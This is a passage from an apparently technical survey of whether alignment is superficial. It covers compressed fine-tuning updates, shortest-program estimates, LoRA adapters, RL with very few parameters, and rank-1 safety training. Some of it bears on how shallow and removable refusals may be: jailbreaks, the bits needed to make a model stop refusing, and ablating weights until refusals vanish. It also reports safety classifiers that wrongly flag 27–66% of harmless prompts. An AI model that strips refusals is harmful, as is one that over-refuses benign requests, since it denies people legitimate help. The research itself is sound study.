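| Truncated to rank 128, adjusted | 43.3 | 11.8 | 5.85 |

Truncation did worst on conversation, probably because it removes the many weak directions that Altaf found to hold most of an update's energy. Storing the signs, by contrast, keeps a rough version of every direction.

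The full title of the BitDelta paper suggests that a fine-tune "may only be worth one bit", meaning one bit per weight. For Llama 2 7B, the compressed update is 1.24 GB, compared with 13.48 GB for the full model. This is less than the sixteenfold reduction expected from going from 16 bits per weight to one, because BitDelta leaves the embedding and output matrices uncompressed.

The scale α matters as well as the signs. *BitDelta*'s adjustment of α recovered most of the lost TruthfulQA score, and *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) found that small errors in the scale could noticeably lower performance. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* uses a separate scale for each row or column. With this change, a compressed Llama-3.1-8B chat model scored 0.28 points higher on average than with BitDelta.

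That average comes from five multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. Base models already do fairly well on these, so a compression method that erased the whole update would still score well. Liu and colleagues therefore focused on the three tests in the table, where base models tend to struggle. But a high score on these tests doesn't always show that the update survived. Llama 2 70B, for example, solves 52.7% of GSM8K problems before chat training and 47.6% after it.

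### More bits for the stronger directions

Ping and colleagues tested truncation and BitDelta on a wider range of models and found that both damaged maths and code models. Their method, Delta-CoMe, gives stronger directions more bits. It stores the two strongest directions at 8 bits per number, the next 32 at 3 bits, and further directions at 2 bits until the space runs out, then deletes the rest. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a budget of one bit per weight, this keeps about 1,000 directions, compared with 128 if every direction were stored at 16 bits. Delta-CoMe also uses sample inputs to guide the rounding, which reduces the error in a layer's outputs.

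The table shows results for 7-billion-parameter models, with every update at a sixteenth of its full size.

| Model | Test | Base | Full update | Truncation | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath | GSM8K | 11.0 | 55.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 53.6 |
| Magicoder | HumanEval | 38.4 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat | SafetyBench | 41.7 | 59.5 | 55.4 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat | TruthfulQA | 38.9 | 44.6 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 47.0 |

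Across eight tests, Delta-CoMe averaged 53.2, compared with 53.5 for the uncompressed models. Ping and colleagues chose the 8-3-2 split based on its GSM8K score, so the GSM8K result in the table may slightly overstate the method's performance. The gains on the other tests don't have this problem.

Storing one sign bit per weight preserved nearly all of Llama 2 Chat's gain on SafetyBench but lost about a quarter of the maths gain and over 40% of the code gain. This is only weak evidence that safety training needs less precise weights than maths training does. SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model refuses a harmful request, and the comparison involves different models with different amounts of training.

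### Where compression fails

Newer models are harder to compress because developers train them on much more data after pretraining. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four different amounts of maths data and kept the rest of the set-up the same.

| Training examples | Mean absolute change per weight | Mean singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 |
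| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 |

The older compression methods lost more of the models' performance as the updates grew. Sign compression misses about the same share of an update whatever its size, so doubling the update doubles the error added to the base weights. Truncation has the same problem. The mean singular value also grew sevenfold while the mean change per weight grew only about fourfold, so the larger updates were probably spread more evenly over their directions, which makes truncation less efficient.

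D-QRELO combines the two methods. It first compresses the update to signs and a scale, then computes the remaining error,

R = ΔW − α · sign(ΔW),

and stores a truncated version of R. The signs take one bit per weight, and the truncated error takes another bit in the main experiments, for an eighth of the original size. The table compares the methods on heavily trained models. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and "R1-Llama-8B" is Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

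| Model and test | Base | Full update | Signs only (1/16) | Truncation (1/8) | Delta-CoMe (1/8) | D-QRELO (1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B maths model, GSM8K | 5.5 | 88.9 | 39.2 | 69.8 | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| R1-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 0 | 44.2 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, IFEval | 34.6 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 75.4 | 80.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 30.4 | 10.7 | 16.1 | 23.1 | 24.9 |

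Across five models, D-QRELO lost an average of 6% of the gain from fine-tuning, Delta-CoMe lost 14%, truncation lost 36%, and keeping only the signs lost 56%. Li and colleagues label the signs-only results "BitDelta", but the comparison is unfair to BitDelta. The signs-only method had half as many bits as the others, and its scores are identical to those of plain sign compression in a separate test, so the experiment probably left out BitDelta's step for adjusting the scales.

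The two rows for Qwen3-4B-Instruct are the most informative about superficial alignment because they come from a single update. With signs alone, the model kept about 70% of its gain in following explicit instructions but only 3% of its gain in programming. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same pattern, keeping 74% of the instruction-following gain while its programming score fell below the base model's. A rough copy of the update evidently preserves instruction following much better than the ability to solve hard problems. That fits the idea that format and style are easier to store, although long programs may simply give small errors more chances to matter.

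A badly compressed update can make a model perform worse than its base model. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved 92.3% of the problems on the MATH benchmark, and its base model solved 64.2%. Keeping only the signs of the update lowered the score to 21.0%. Compressing the update with D-QRELO instead gave 91.4%.

D-QRELO also did better than an adapter of about the same size trained on the same maths data, scoring 84.8% on GSM8K against the adapter's 74.4%. The adapter still did better than truncation, although both produce low-rank updates. Training within a rank limit can therefore produce a better low-rank update than truncating a finished full-rank one.

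### The length of the shortest program

All these methods start from a finished update and try to preserve the model it produces. Vergara-Browne and colleagues asked how much information it takes to reach a given score on a task, by any means. They define the complexity of task T at score δ, given a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program P that has access to θ and scores at least δ on T.

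In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many practically useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the whole trade-off between program length and score, without setting a limit for "short" or a minimum score.

They built programs of three kinds:

- **Data programs** contain compressed training examples. The program decompresses a batch with the model's help, trains the model on it, and then continues with the next batch. Under the compression scheme, a token to which the model gives probability q takes about log₂(1/q) bits, so text that the model predicts well takes little space.
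- **Adapter programs** contain the weights of a finished LoRA adapter. In one version, training also chooses the adapter's rank and the number of bits per weight.
- **Prompt programs** leave the model unchanged and contain a compressed prompt with a few examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.

The length includes the Python script and any stored data or weights, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. An adapter program can therefore benefit from a large training set without containing it.

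A program of only 4,358 bits raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems. Most of those bits were the script itself, which takes 2,832 bits for data programs and 3,704 for prompt programs. On English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Instruction following took longer programs, and all the models reached their best IFEval scores with slightly more than 10 million bits.

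Prompt programs generally gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, data programs at medium lengths, and adapter programs at the longest. The three traditional arguments for the hypothesis therefore correspond to different parts of a single curve of score against program length.

### Comparing the scales

These program lengths are far below one bit per weight.

| What is stored | Bits | Size |
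|---|---|---|
| One bit per weight, 3-billion-parameter model | 3 billion | 375 MB |
| GSM8K training data | 30 million | about 4 MB |
| Program for the best IFEval scores | just over 10 million | about 1.25 MB |
| Program with which Olmo 3 32B scores 78.4% on GSM8K | 1.2 million | 151 KB |
| Program with which Olmo 3 32B scores 72.2% on GSM8K | 4,358 | 545 bytes |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that one bit per weight greatly overstates how much information fine-tuning adds. Anyone with the base model, the training data and the exact training script can recreate the update by running the script. The update therefore can't contain much more information than the data and the script, however many weights it changes.

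The argument works for a small dataset like GSM8K, but commercial-scale post-training data is much larger. The Olmo 3 family's post-training used about 45 billion tokens. Even if each token compressed to one bit, the data would take 5.6 GB, while an update stored at one bit per weight would take 0.9 GB for the 7-billion-parameter model. For a developer's full post-training run, a compressed update may well be a shorter description than the data.

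A compressed update is meant to reproduce everything the fine-tuned model does, whereas a task program only has to reach a certain score on one task. The size of a 545-byte program for maths problems is therefore weak evidence of how much information it would take to reproduce a chat model's tone, factual habits and refusals together.

### What post-training does to program length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared random, pretrained and post-trained weights. On GSM8K, the best program for Olmo 3 7B scored 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights, but the higher score took about 5 million bits. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% with pretrained weights, and the higher score took about 25 million bits. With post-trained weights, the models did well with very short programs, and adding bits beyond about 10,000 had little effect.

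On this account, pretraining makes high scores possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach them. Post-training can also raise the best score. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Gains that large are hard to describe as just a change of format, unless much longer programs could have produced them from the pretrained weights.

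This result is harder to interpret because both models' post-training included material derived from GSM8K's training set and instructions of the kind used in IFEval. The researchers therefore also ran the comparison on translation and on a test of logical inference.

### Objections from data scaling and the output layer

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argued that if post-training taught only style, a small number of examples should be enough to reach a model's best performance. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 or so examples of maths, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

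P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. This can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it showed no early plateau.

They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama 3 models by type of error. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. They also trained Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the GSM8K model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K model's 0.24% of the time. In preference ratings like those in the original LIMA study, a model can evidently score well for its assistant style even when its answers are wrong.

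Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis shouldn't require performance to level off quickly. Their definition includes the target score, so a short program can reach a good score even if a slightly better score needs far more information. In their results, going from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K took about 275 times as many bits, and even their longest programs brought little further improvement.

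The reply succeeds by weakening the hypothesis. The claim that short programs can reach good scores is compatible with everything Raghavendra and colleagues found, but it no longer implies that alignment training adds only style. Without an agreed limit on program length, it is also hard to say what result would refute the claim.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defines "superficial" by where a change occurs in the network. Its method freezes the base model except for the last matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token, and trains that matrix to imitate the chat model's token probabilities. This can change how likely each token is, but not how the earlier layers process the text.

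For Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, this was enough to reproduce all of the measured improvement in safety and toxicity. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests, while the real chat model and the imitation gave none. On average, the imitation recovered 78% of the improvement on TruthfulQA but only 58% of the improvement on GSM8K. In one example, it worked through a problem step by step as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The researchers conclude that much of alignment is superficial, but not the part that improves reasoning.

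Vergara-Browne and colleagues also trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, which gave neither short programs nor high scores. They see no reason why superficial knowledge should be limited to what one linear layer can extract. The output matrix is also large. In Llama 2 7B it has 131 million entries, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each, so a change confined to it still takes a lot of storage.

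This answers the objection only if superficiality means having a short description. The output-layer experiment concerns the kind of computation that has to change. Its safety result shows that a shallow change can produce the safe answers, but not that the developer's training produced them that way.

### Why the estimates are only upper bounds

The length of a working program is only an upper bound on the number of bits a task needs, because a shorter program might exist. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the true complexity is unknown for every task in these experiments.

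Some of the estimates are probably far too high. With pretrained SmolLM3 weights, the GSM8K score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits, the size of a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The training set had 395,000 maths examples, so 50 billion bits is about 16 KB per example, far more than a worked school maths problem needs. A program that contained the examples and repeated the training run exactly would therefore take far fewer bits.

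The bounds can support the claim that an adaptation is superficial, but they can't show that one is deep. If the shortest known program for a behaviour is long, the behaviour may need a lot of information, or researchers may not have found a shorter one. The same applies to compressed updates, since D-QRELO recovered gains that earlier methods had lost at the same size.

The main measurement for safety alignment is still missing, namely how many bits it takes to make a base model reliably refuse harmful requests, or to make a chat model stop refusing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation, instruction following and logical inference, but not refusal. They write of "adapting" models to avoid confusion with AI safety.

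## Training a chat model with a low-rank adapter

Compression means looking for a smaller description of a finished update, whereas an adapter limits the update before training starts. If a small adapter can turn a base model into a good chat model, then a small change is enough. Such results are one of the main arguments for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### How an adapter works

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains a correction alongside it. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the steps are:

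1. Freeze W, so that training can't change it.
2. Add two thin matrices: A, with r rows and n columns, and B, with m rows and r columns. The number r is the adapter's rank.
3. Fill A with random numbers and B with zeros.
4. Compute the layer's output as Wx + (α/r)BAx, where α is a fixed scaling constant.
5. Train only A and B.
6. After training, add (α/r)BA to W if a single set of weights is more convenient.

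A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8% as many. Adding the trained adapter to the matrix still changes nearly every weight, except where the change is small enough to be rounded away.

Because B starts at zero, so does BA, and training begins from an exact copy of the base model. A can't start at zero as well. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix, the gradients for the two thin matrices are

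∂L/∂B = (α/r) G Aᵀ and ∂L/∂A = (α/r) Bᵀ G.

When A starts with random values and B starts at zero, the first training step changes only B, and A begins to change once B is no longer zero. If both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change.

Dividing by r makes adapters of different ranks comparable. BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, and the first training step changes each by the same amount on average. Dividing the sum by r gives their average, so the size of the first step doesn't depend on the rank.

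### From intrinsic dimension to chat models

LoRA grew out of research on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of adjustable values with which training can still reach a chosen score. Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced the measure in 2018, and Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning of language models in 2020. The method writes all the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the pretrained model, P is a fixed random matrix and z is a short vector. Training adjusts only z. According to *Not How Many, But Which*, a few hundred values were enough, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* gives the target score as 90% of what full fine-tuning, the training of all the weights, achieves.

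A low intrinsic dimension does not imply a low rank. Each number in z moves all the weights in its own random pattern, which almost certainly has full rank, so two hundred numbers can produce a full-rank update. When Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021, the idea that fine-tuning updates have low rank was therefore an additional hypothesis.

LoRA greatly reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) report in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that LoRA adapted GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with only 37.7 million trainable parameters. This cut memory use from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, with comparable scores. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with a frozen base model compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their method, QLoRA, could fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48 GB graphics processor, and they used it to train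 chat models.

Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) recount in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* that, in the QLoRA experiments on LLaMA 7B, adapters on those two matrices fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapters on all the matrices matched it.

### Supervised fine-tuning with adapters

In September 2025, John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *LoRA Without Regret*, a broad comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning. It covers ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Each supervised run made one pass through either Tulu 3, which contains instruction data, or part of OpenThoughts 3, which contains worked reasoning. The researchers compared loss rather than benchmark scores because loss gives cleaner results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the example answers.

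The experiments covered a range of learning rates for every rank. The best rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would put one at a disadvantage.

With tuned learning rates, high-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same loss curve. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapters running out of capacity. Their loss kept falling, but each further step reduced it by less.

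Adapters also did worse than full fine-tuning when each step used a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help. On Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices did worse than rank-128 adapters on the MLP matrices, although both had about 250 million trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters didn't improve results further.

The difference between attention and MLP adapters seems to come partly from how much they can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters to memorise random token sequences. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so an adapter can only get better at predicting them by storing information about them. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per trainable parameter, attention adapters of about the same size stored 2.03, and full fine-tuning stored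 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the amount was still rising when training stopped.

Full fine-tuning had a small but consistent advantage in a larger set of comparisons. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 comparisons, but rank-64 adapters achieved a median of 98% of its improvement. The average gap shrank from 0.008 nats (a unit of loss) in the smallest model to 0.003 in the largest, with 32 billion parameters. In a separate test on two of the models, raising the rank from 8 to 64 helped slightly, and raising it further to 128 barely helped.

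Some published accuracy gaps between low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning may come from unequal tuning. Alderete and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning was 2–3 percentage points more accurate than adapters. When they chose both rates by the same search for one of the two model types, the gap closed. Adapters can also need more steps to reach the same result. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), a rank-8 adapter completed the same reasoning curriculum as full fine-tuning but took 1.56 times as many steps, in a single run of each.

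### When adapters learn less

Biderman and colleagues found much larger gaps when they trained Llama 2 7B on code and maths. They used either question-and-answer data or up to 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, as in pretraining. The table gives the best scores.

| Training data | Test | Rank-256 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code questions and answers | HumanEval | 49.8% | 49.7% |
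| Maths questions and answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Code text | HumanEval | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Maths text | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |

On question-and-answer data, a high rank almost closed the gap. More common ranks did not close it for code. After four passes through the data, a rank-16 adapter scored 35.8% on HumanEval and a rank-64 adapter scored 41.7%.

Limited storage capacity doesn't easily explain why the rank-64 adapter learned less than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines estimate that memorising a dataset takes roughly one bit per token, so the 73 million tokens of code data would take about 73 million bits. A rank-64 adapter on all the matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 160 million parameters. At 2 bits each, they could store about 320 million bits, more than enough for the data. Gradient descent may be less effective when it updates two multiplied matrices than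 when it updates the whole matrix directly.

Biderman and colleagues found no such gap for general chat training. They fine-tuned the same model on Tülu-v2-mix, a varied set of instructions and conversations, and even lower-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning on MT-Bench. Conversational quality therefore needed less rank than programming did, which is consistent with the compression results for the two abilities in the previous section.

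These experiments are much smaller than a developer's post-training. Memorising the roughly 45 billion tokens used to post-train the Olmo 3 family would take about 45 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.7 billion parameters and could store perhaps 1.4 to 2.4 billion bits. An adapter might still be enough, because a model can learn from its training data without memorising it. But matching full fine-tuning on thousands of examples doesn't show that an adapter would match it on tens of billions of tokens.

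### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

In RL, even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within noise, when the learning rates were suitable. Thinking Machines tested this by training the Llama 3.1 8B base model on problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH collection, rewarding correct answers. They chose Llama because Qwen's developers had included pretraining material that improves its maths.

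They then trained the Qwen3-8B base model on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. Models trained with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning improved almost identically, and both began to backtrack and check their own work. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the results, reports that a rank-1 adapter on SmolLM3 matched full fine-tuning over 500 steps. That test compared reward during training, not scores on new problems.

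Thinking Machines had expected this because RL supplies little information. In their algorithm, each sampled answer, or episode, contributes the update

G = S · Adv,

where S is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the advantage Adv is the answer's reward compared with the average for the same problem. S depends on the model and the answer it wrote. Only the advantage depends on which answers the reward favours. If the advantage can take B different values, an episode therefore supplies at most log₂ B bits of information about the reward, or one bit if there are two values. The MATH run had about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters.

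Converting the adapter's parameters to bits, so that both sides of the comparison use the same unit, strengthens the argument. Tan and colleagues measured a capacity of 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter for rank-1 adapters. At that rate, 3 million parameters could store 6 to 7.5 million bits, roughly 20 times the information the rewards supplied. The factor is approximate because they measured smaller models. Thinking Machines apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained on 5.3 million episodes, and predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

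The limit covers only what the model learns about the reward, but RL can also reinforce the text of a rewarded answer. Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, once with SFT and once with GRPO. Both reached about 94–96% accuracy. The SFT adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, while the GRPO adapter stored about 57.

In another task, the training data contained random codes that the model could learn only from the target answers. The model stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes when trained with SFT and none when trained with GRPO. During GRPO, it rarely or never guessed a code correctly, so it had almost no rewarded answers to learn from. RL of this kind mostly strengthens answers that the model already gives fairly often, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

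The small amount of information in a reward may not fully explain why small adapters work. *SRPO* (2026) gives a model feedback on each token of its own answers, which supplies far more information than a single reward. A rank-128 adapter still reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems.

The argument also doesn't show how large an ordinary RL update is. Full fine-tuning also received at most 320,000 bits, but it could change every weight. Much of that change can come from the random choice of answers and from directions in the weights that don't affect the reward. Most of the released RL and preference updates described earlier have stable ranks of about 7 to 89, compared with exactly 1 for a rank-1 adapter.

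### Adapters with a handful of trained numbers

Rank 1 is not the lower limit. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed TinyLoRA, which computes each update as

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V contain the strongest singular directions and values of the pretrained matrix W, and the main experiments use two of each. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which several weight matrices can share. If all the weight matrices in a model share one set of 13 numbers, the whole adapter has 13 parameters and takes up 26 bytes in bf16.

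Training 13 parameters with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT on the example answers reached only 83% and 84% with the same parameter counts. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT has to fit every token of the example answers, including details that don't affect correctness, while the reward in RL identifies what matters.

Some of the GSM8K gain may come from learning the expected answer format, because the same untrained model scores 88.2% in the second experiment. That experiment trained on harder problems and used six maths tests, for which the table gives average scores.

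| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | – |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the instruct model two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave it 87%. The maths model needed 392 parameters to reach 70% of its gain from full fine-tuning. The scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another study, so small differences mean little.

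Thirteen bf16 numbers take up 208 bits. The GSM8K run sampled about 90,000 answers, so at one bit per episode, its rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. That limit can evidently be hundreds of times higher than what a task requires.

The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, but the experiments tested only maths and started mainly from instruct models, so they show that a little training can improve a chat model but not that it can create one. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

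Which parameters are trainable can matter more than how many there are. *Not How Many, But Which* froze the adapter's matrix A and trained only 10,000 entries of B. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9.5% on GSM8K before training and 9.8% after RL with randomly selected entries. It scored 64.2% when the trainable entries were ones whose gradients pointed consistently in one direction over a sample of problems, compared with 62.8% when the whole adapter was trained. The selection method made little difference in SFT of the same model on instruction data with 50,000 trainable entries, where the average score was 61.6% with random selection and 61.9% with selection by gradient.

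The difference comes from how consistent the gradients were from step to step. In SFT, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of 0.76 for this model, so almost any set of entries moved steadily. In RL the similarity was 0.04, and most entries moved back and forth with little net change. A small adapter's failure is therefore weak evidence that a task needs a large change, because another adapter of the same size may succeed.

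### Equal scores, different weights

An adapter and full fine-tuning can reach the same score through different changes to the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compared the two methods by counting intruder dimensions. These are singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every original singular direction is below a threshold. RoBERTa reached equal accuracy with both methods on six classification tasks, but adapters introduced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions, while full fine-tuning almost never did. In Llama 2 7B trained on maths, the intruder dimensions disappeared when the adapter's rank was 2,048.

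The intruder directions affected behaviour. Adapters generally damaged the models' original language ability less than full fine-tuning did, even at equal accuracy on the new task, but the damage they did cause was concentrated in these directions. Weakening the directions restored much of the lost ability and only slightly reduced accuracy on the new task.

Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, question how much intruders matter. They measured that every method that learned the training data well, including full training of the same matrices, put most of its weight on new directions. They weight directions by singular value instead of counting intruders among the strongest ten, so the two results may not conflict.

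They also found that adapters use much less than their available rank. They trained adapters of rank 896 on the MLP down matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. These matrices have 896 rows, so the adapters could have represented any update, but their effective rank was 361, about 40% of the maximum. Altaf measured about 82% for ordinary SFT updates to the same model. The data differed, but the comparison suggests that writing an update as BA makes it more concentrated even without a limit on rank.

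Adding a penalty that encouraged adapters to spread over more directions improved the fit to the training data and reduced forgetting. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 19.6 to 14.7. The share of new directions hardly changed, so forgetting does not depend only on whether an update introduces new directions.

### Safety training with adapters

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested adapters for safety training. They started with three models, of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. These models solved hard problems but often complied with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with refusals, training either all the weights or rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices.

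Both methods made the models about equally safe on two sets of harmful requests, as judged by a separate safety model. Full fine-tuning lowered the models' scores in maths, science and programming, while the adapters mostly preserved them. In the 14-billion-parameter model, ranks above 1 gave no better trade-off between safety and reasoning. Adapting only the up matrices worked as well as adapting the whole MLP. Adapting them in only 16 middle layers out of 48, which makes a rank-1 change to each of 16 matrices, worked nearly as well.

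The approach failed on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, where adapters no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model, in which an adapter with excess rank damages the original ability by at most roughly

C · (excess rank) / (stable rank of the original ability),

where C is a constant. They argue that reasoning is spread over many directions and tolerates some excess rank, while simple instruction following tolerates less. But the failed test also used a much smaller model, so it can't separate the effect of the original ability from that of size.

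*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also recommends adapters for safety training, using either SFT on refusals or DPO. The adapters are trained only on safety data, while many full fine-tuning recipes mix in general instructions to protect other abilities.

These tests measure only part of safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested direct harmful requests but not jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Tests that contain only harmful requests also can't show whether a model refuses harmless ones. Alderete and colleagues trained small safety classifiers, either with adapters or in full, and these flagged 27–66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

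### What a successful adapter shows about full training

When a low-rank adapter successfully trains a chat model, it shows that a low-rank change to the weights is enough. It doesn't show that ordinary training, which can change every weight, also makes a low-rank change. This distinction matters when judging claims about the depth of alignment, because the adapter result is often offered as evidence of what ordinary training does.

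In the safety experiment, a rank-1 adapter was enough to make the 14-billion-parameter model refuse. But when Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained all the model's weights on the same refusals, the update had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. That is far above 1, though low compared with random noise, whose stable rank would exceed 1,000 in the model's larger square matrices.

Their linear model offers one reason why this can happen. It represents the original ability by a matrix Θ(base) and the new task by a matrix Θ(new), and the two respond to separate directions in the input. The training examples for the new task contain faint noise in the directions that the original ability uses. Full training eventually learns to ignore that noise, which erases the original ability and turns Θ(base) into Θ(new). The update is then

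ΔW = Θ(new) − Θ(base),

and its rank is at least that of the original ability, even if the new task needs only rank 1. A rank-1 adapter can't erase so much, so it learns the new task and leaves the original ability nearly intact. Real training stops long before it erases everything, but the example proves that a high-rank update can come from a task with a rank-1 solution.

The full update also does not necessarily contain the adapter's solution. In the D-QRELO experiments described earlier, an adapter trained on maths data did better than the full update truncated to about the same size. If full training had found the adapter's solution and only added useless directions to it, keeping the update's strongest directions should have worked about as well.

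The starting model also limits the conclusion. An adapter that makes a reasoning model refuse builds on everything the model has already learned, possibly including refusals in its earlier training data. The adapter's size therefore reflects only the last stage of training, not the full change from a base model to a safe chat model.

A rank-1 adapter that produces refusals therefore supports the claim that training a small number of parameters is enough to add refusals to that model. Claiming that a developer's own safety training made a rank-1 change requires comparing the developer's checkpoints from before and after that training. Truncating the real update to rank 1 and testing whether the model still refuses would check the claim directly.

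## Testing whether refusals depend on a few weights

A rank-1 adapter can add refusals to a model, but a developer's chat model may produce its refusals differently. Researchers test which parts of a finished model its refusals depend on by altering different parts and checking whether the model still refuses. Several studies conclude that refusals depend on a few percent of the model or less. However, these studies report percentages of different things, and none reports the share of weights that training changed.

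### Removal and patching

Researchers can remove parts of a model by setting some of its weights or activations to zero. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes from a text. If the model then stops refusing but keeps its other abilities, the removed parts were necessary for its refusals.

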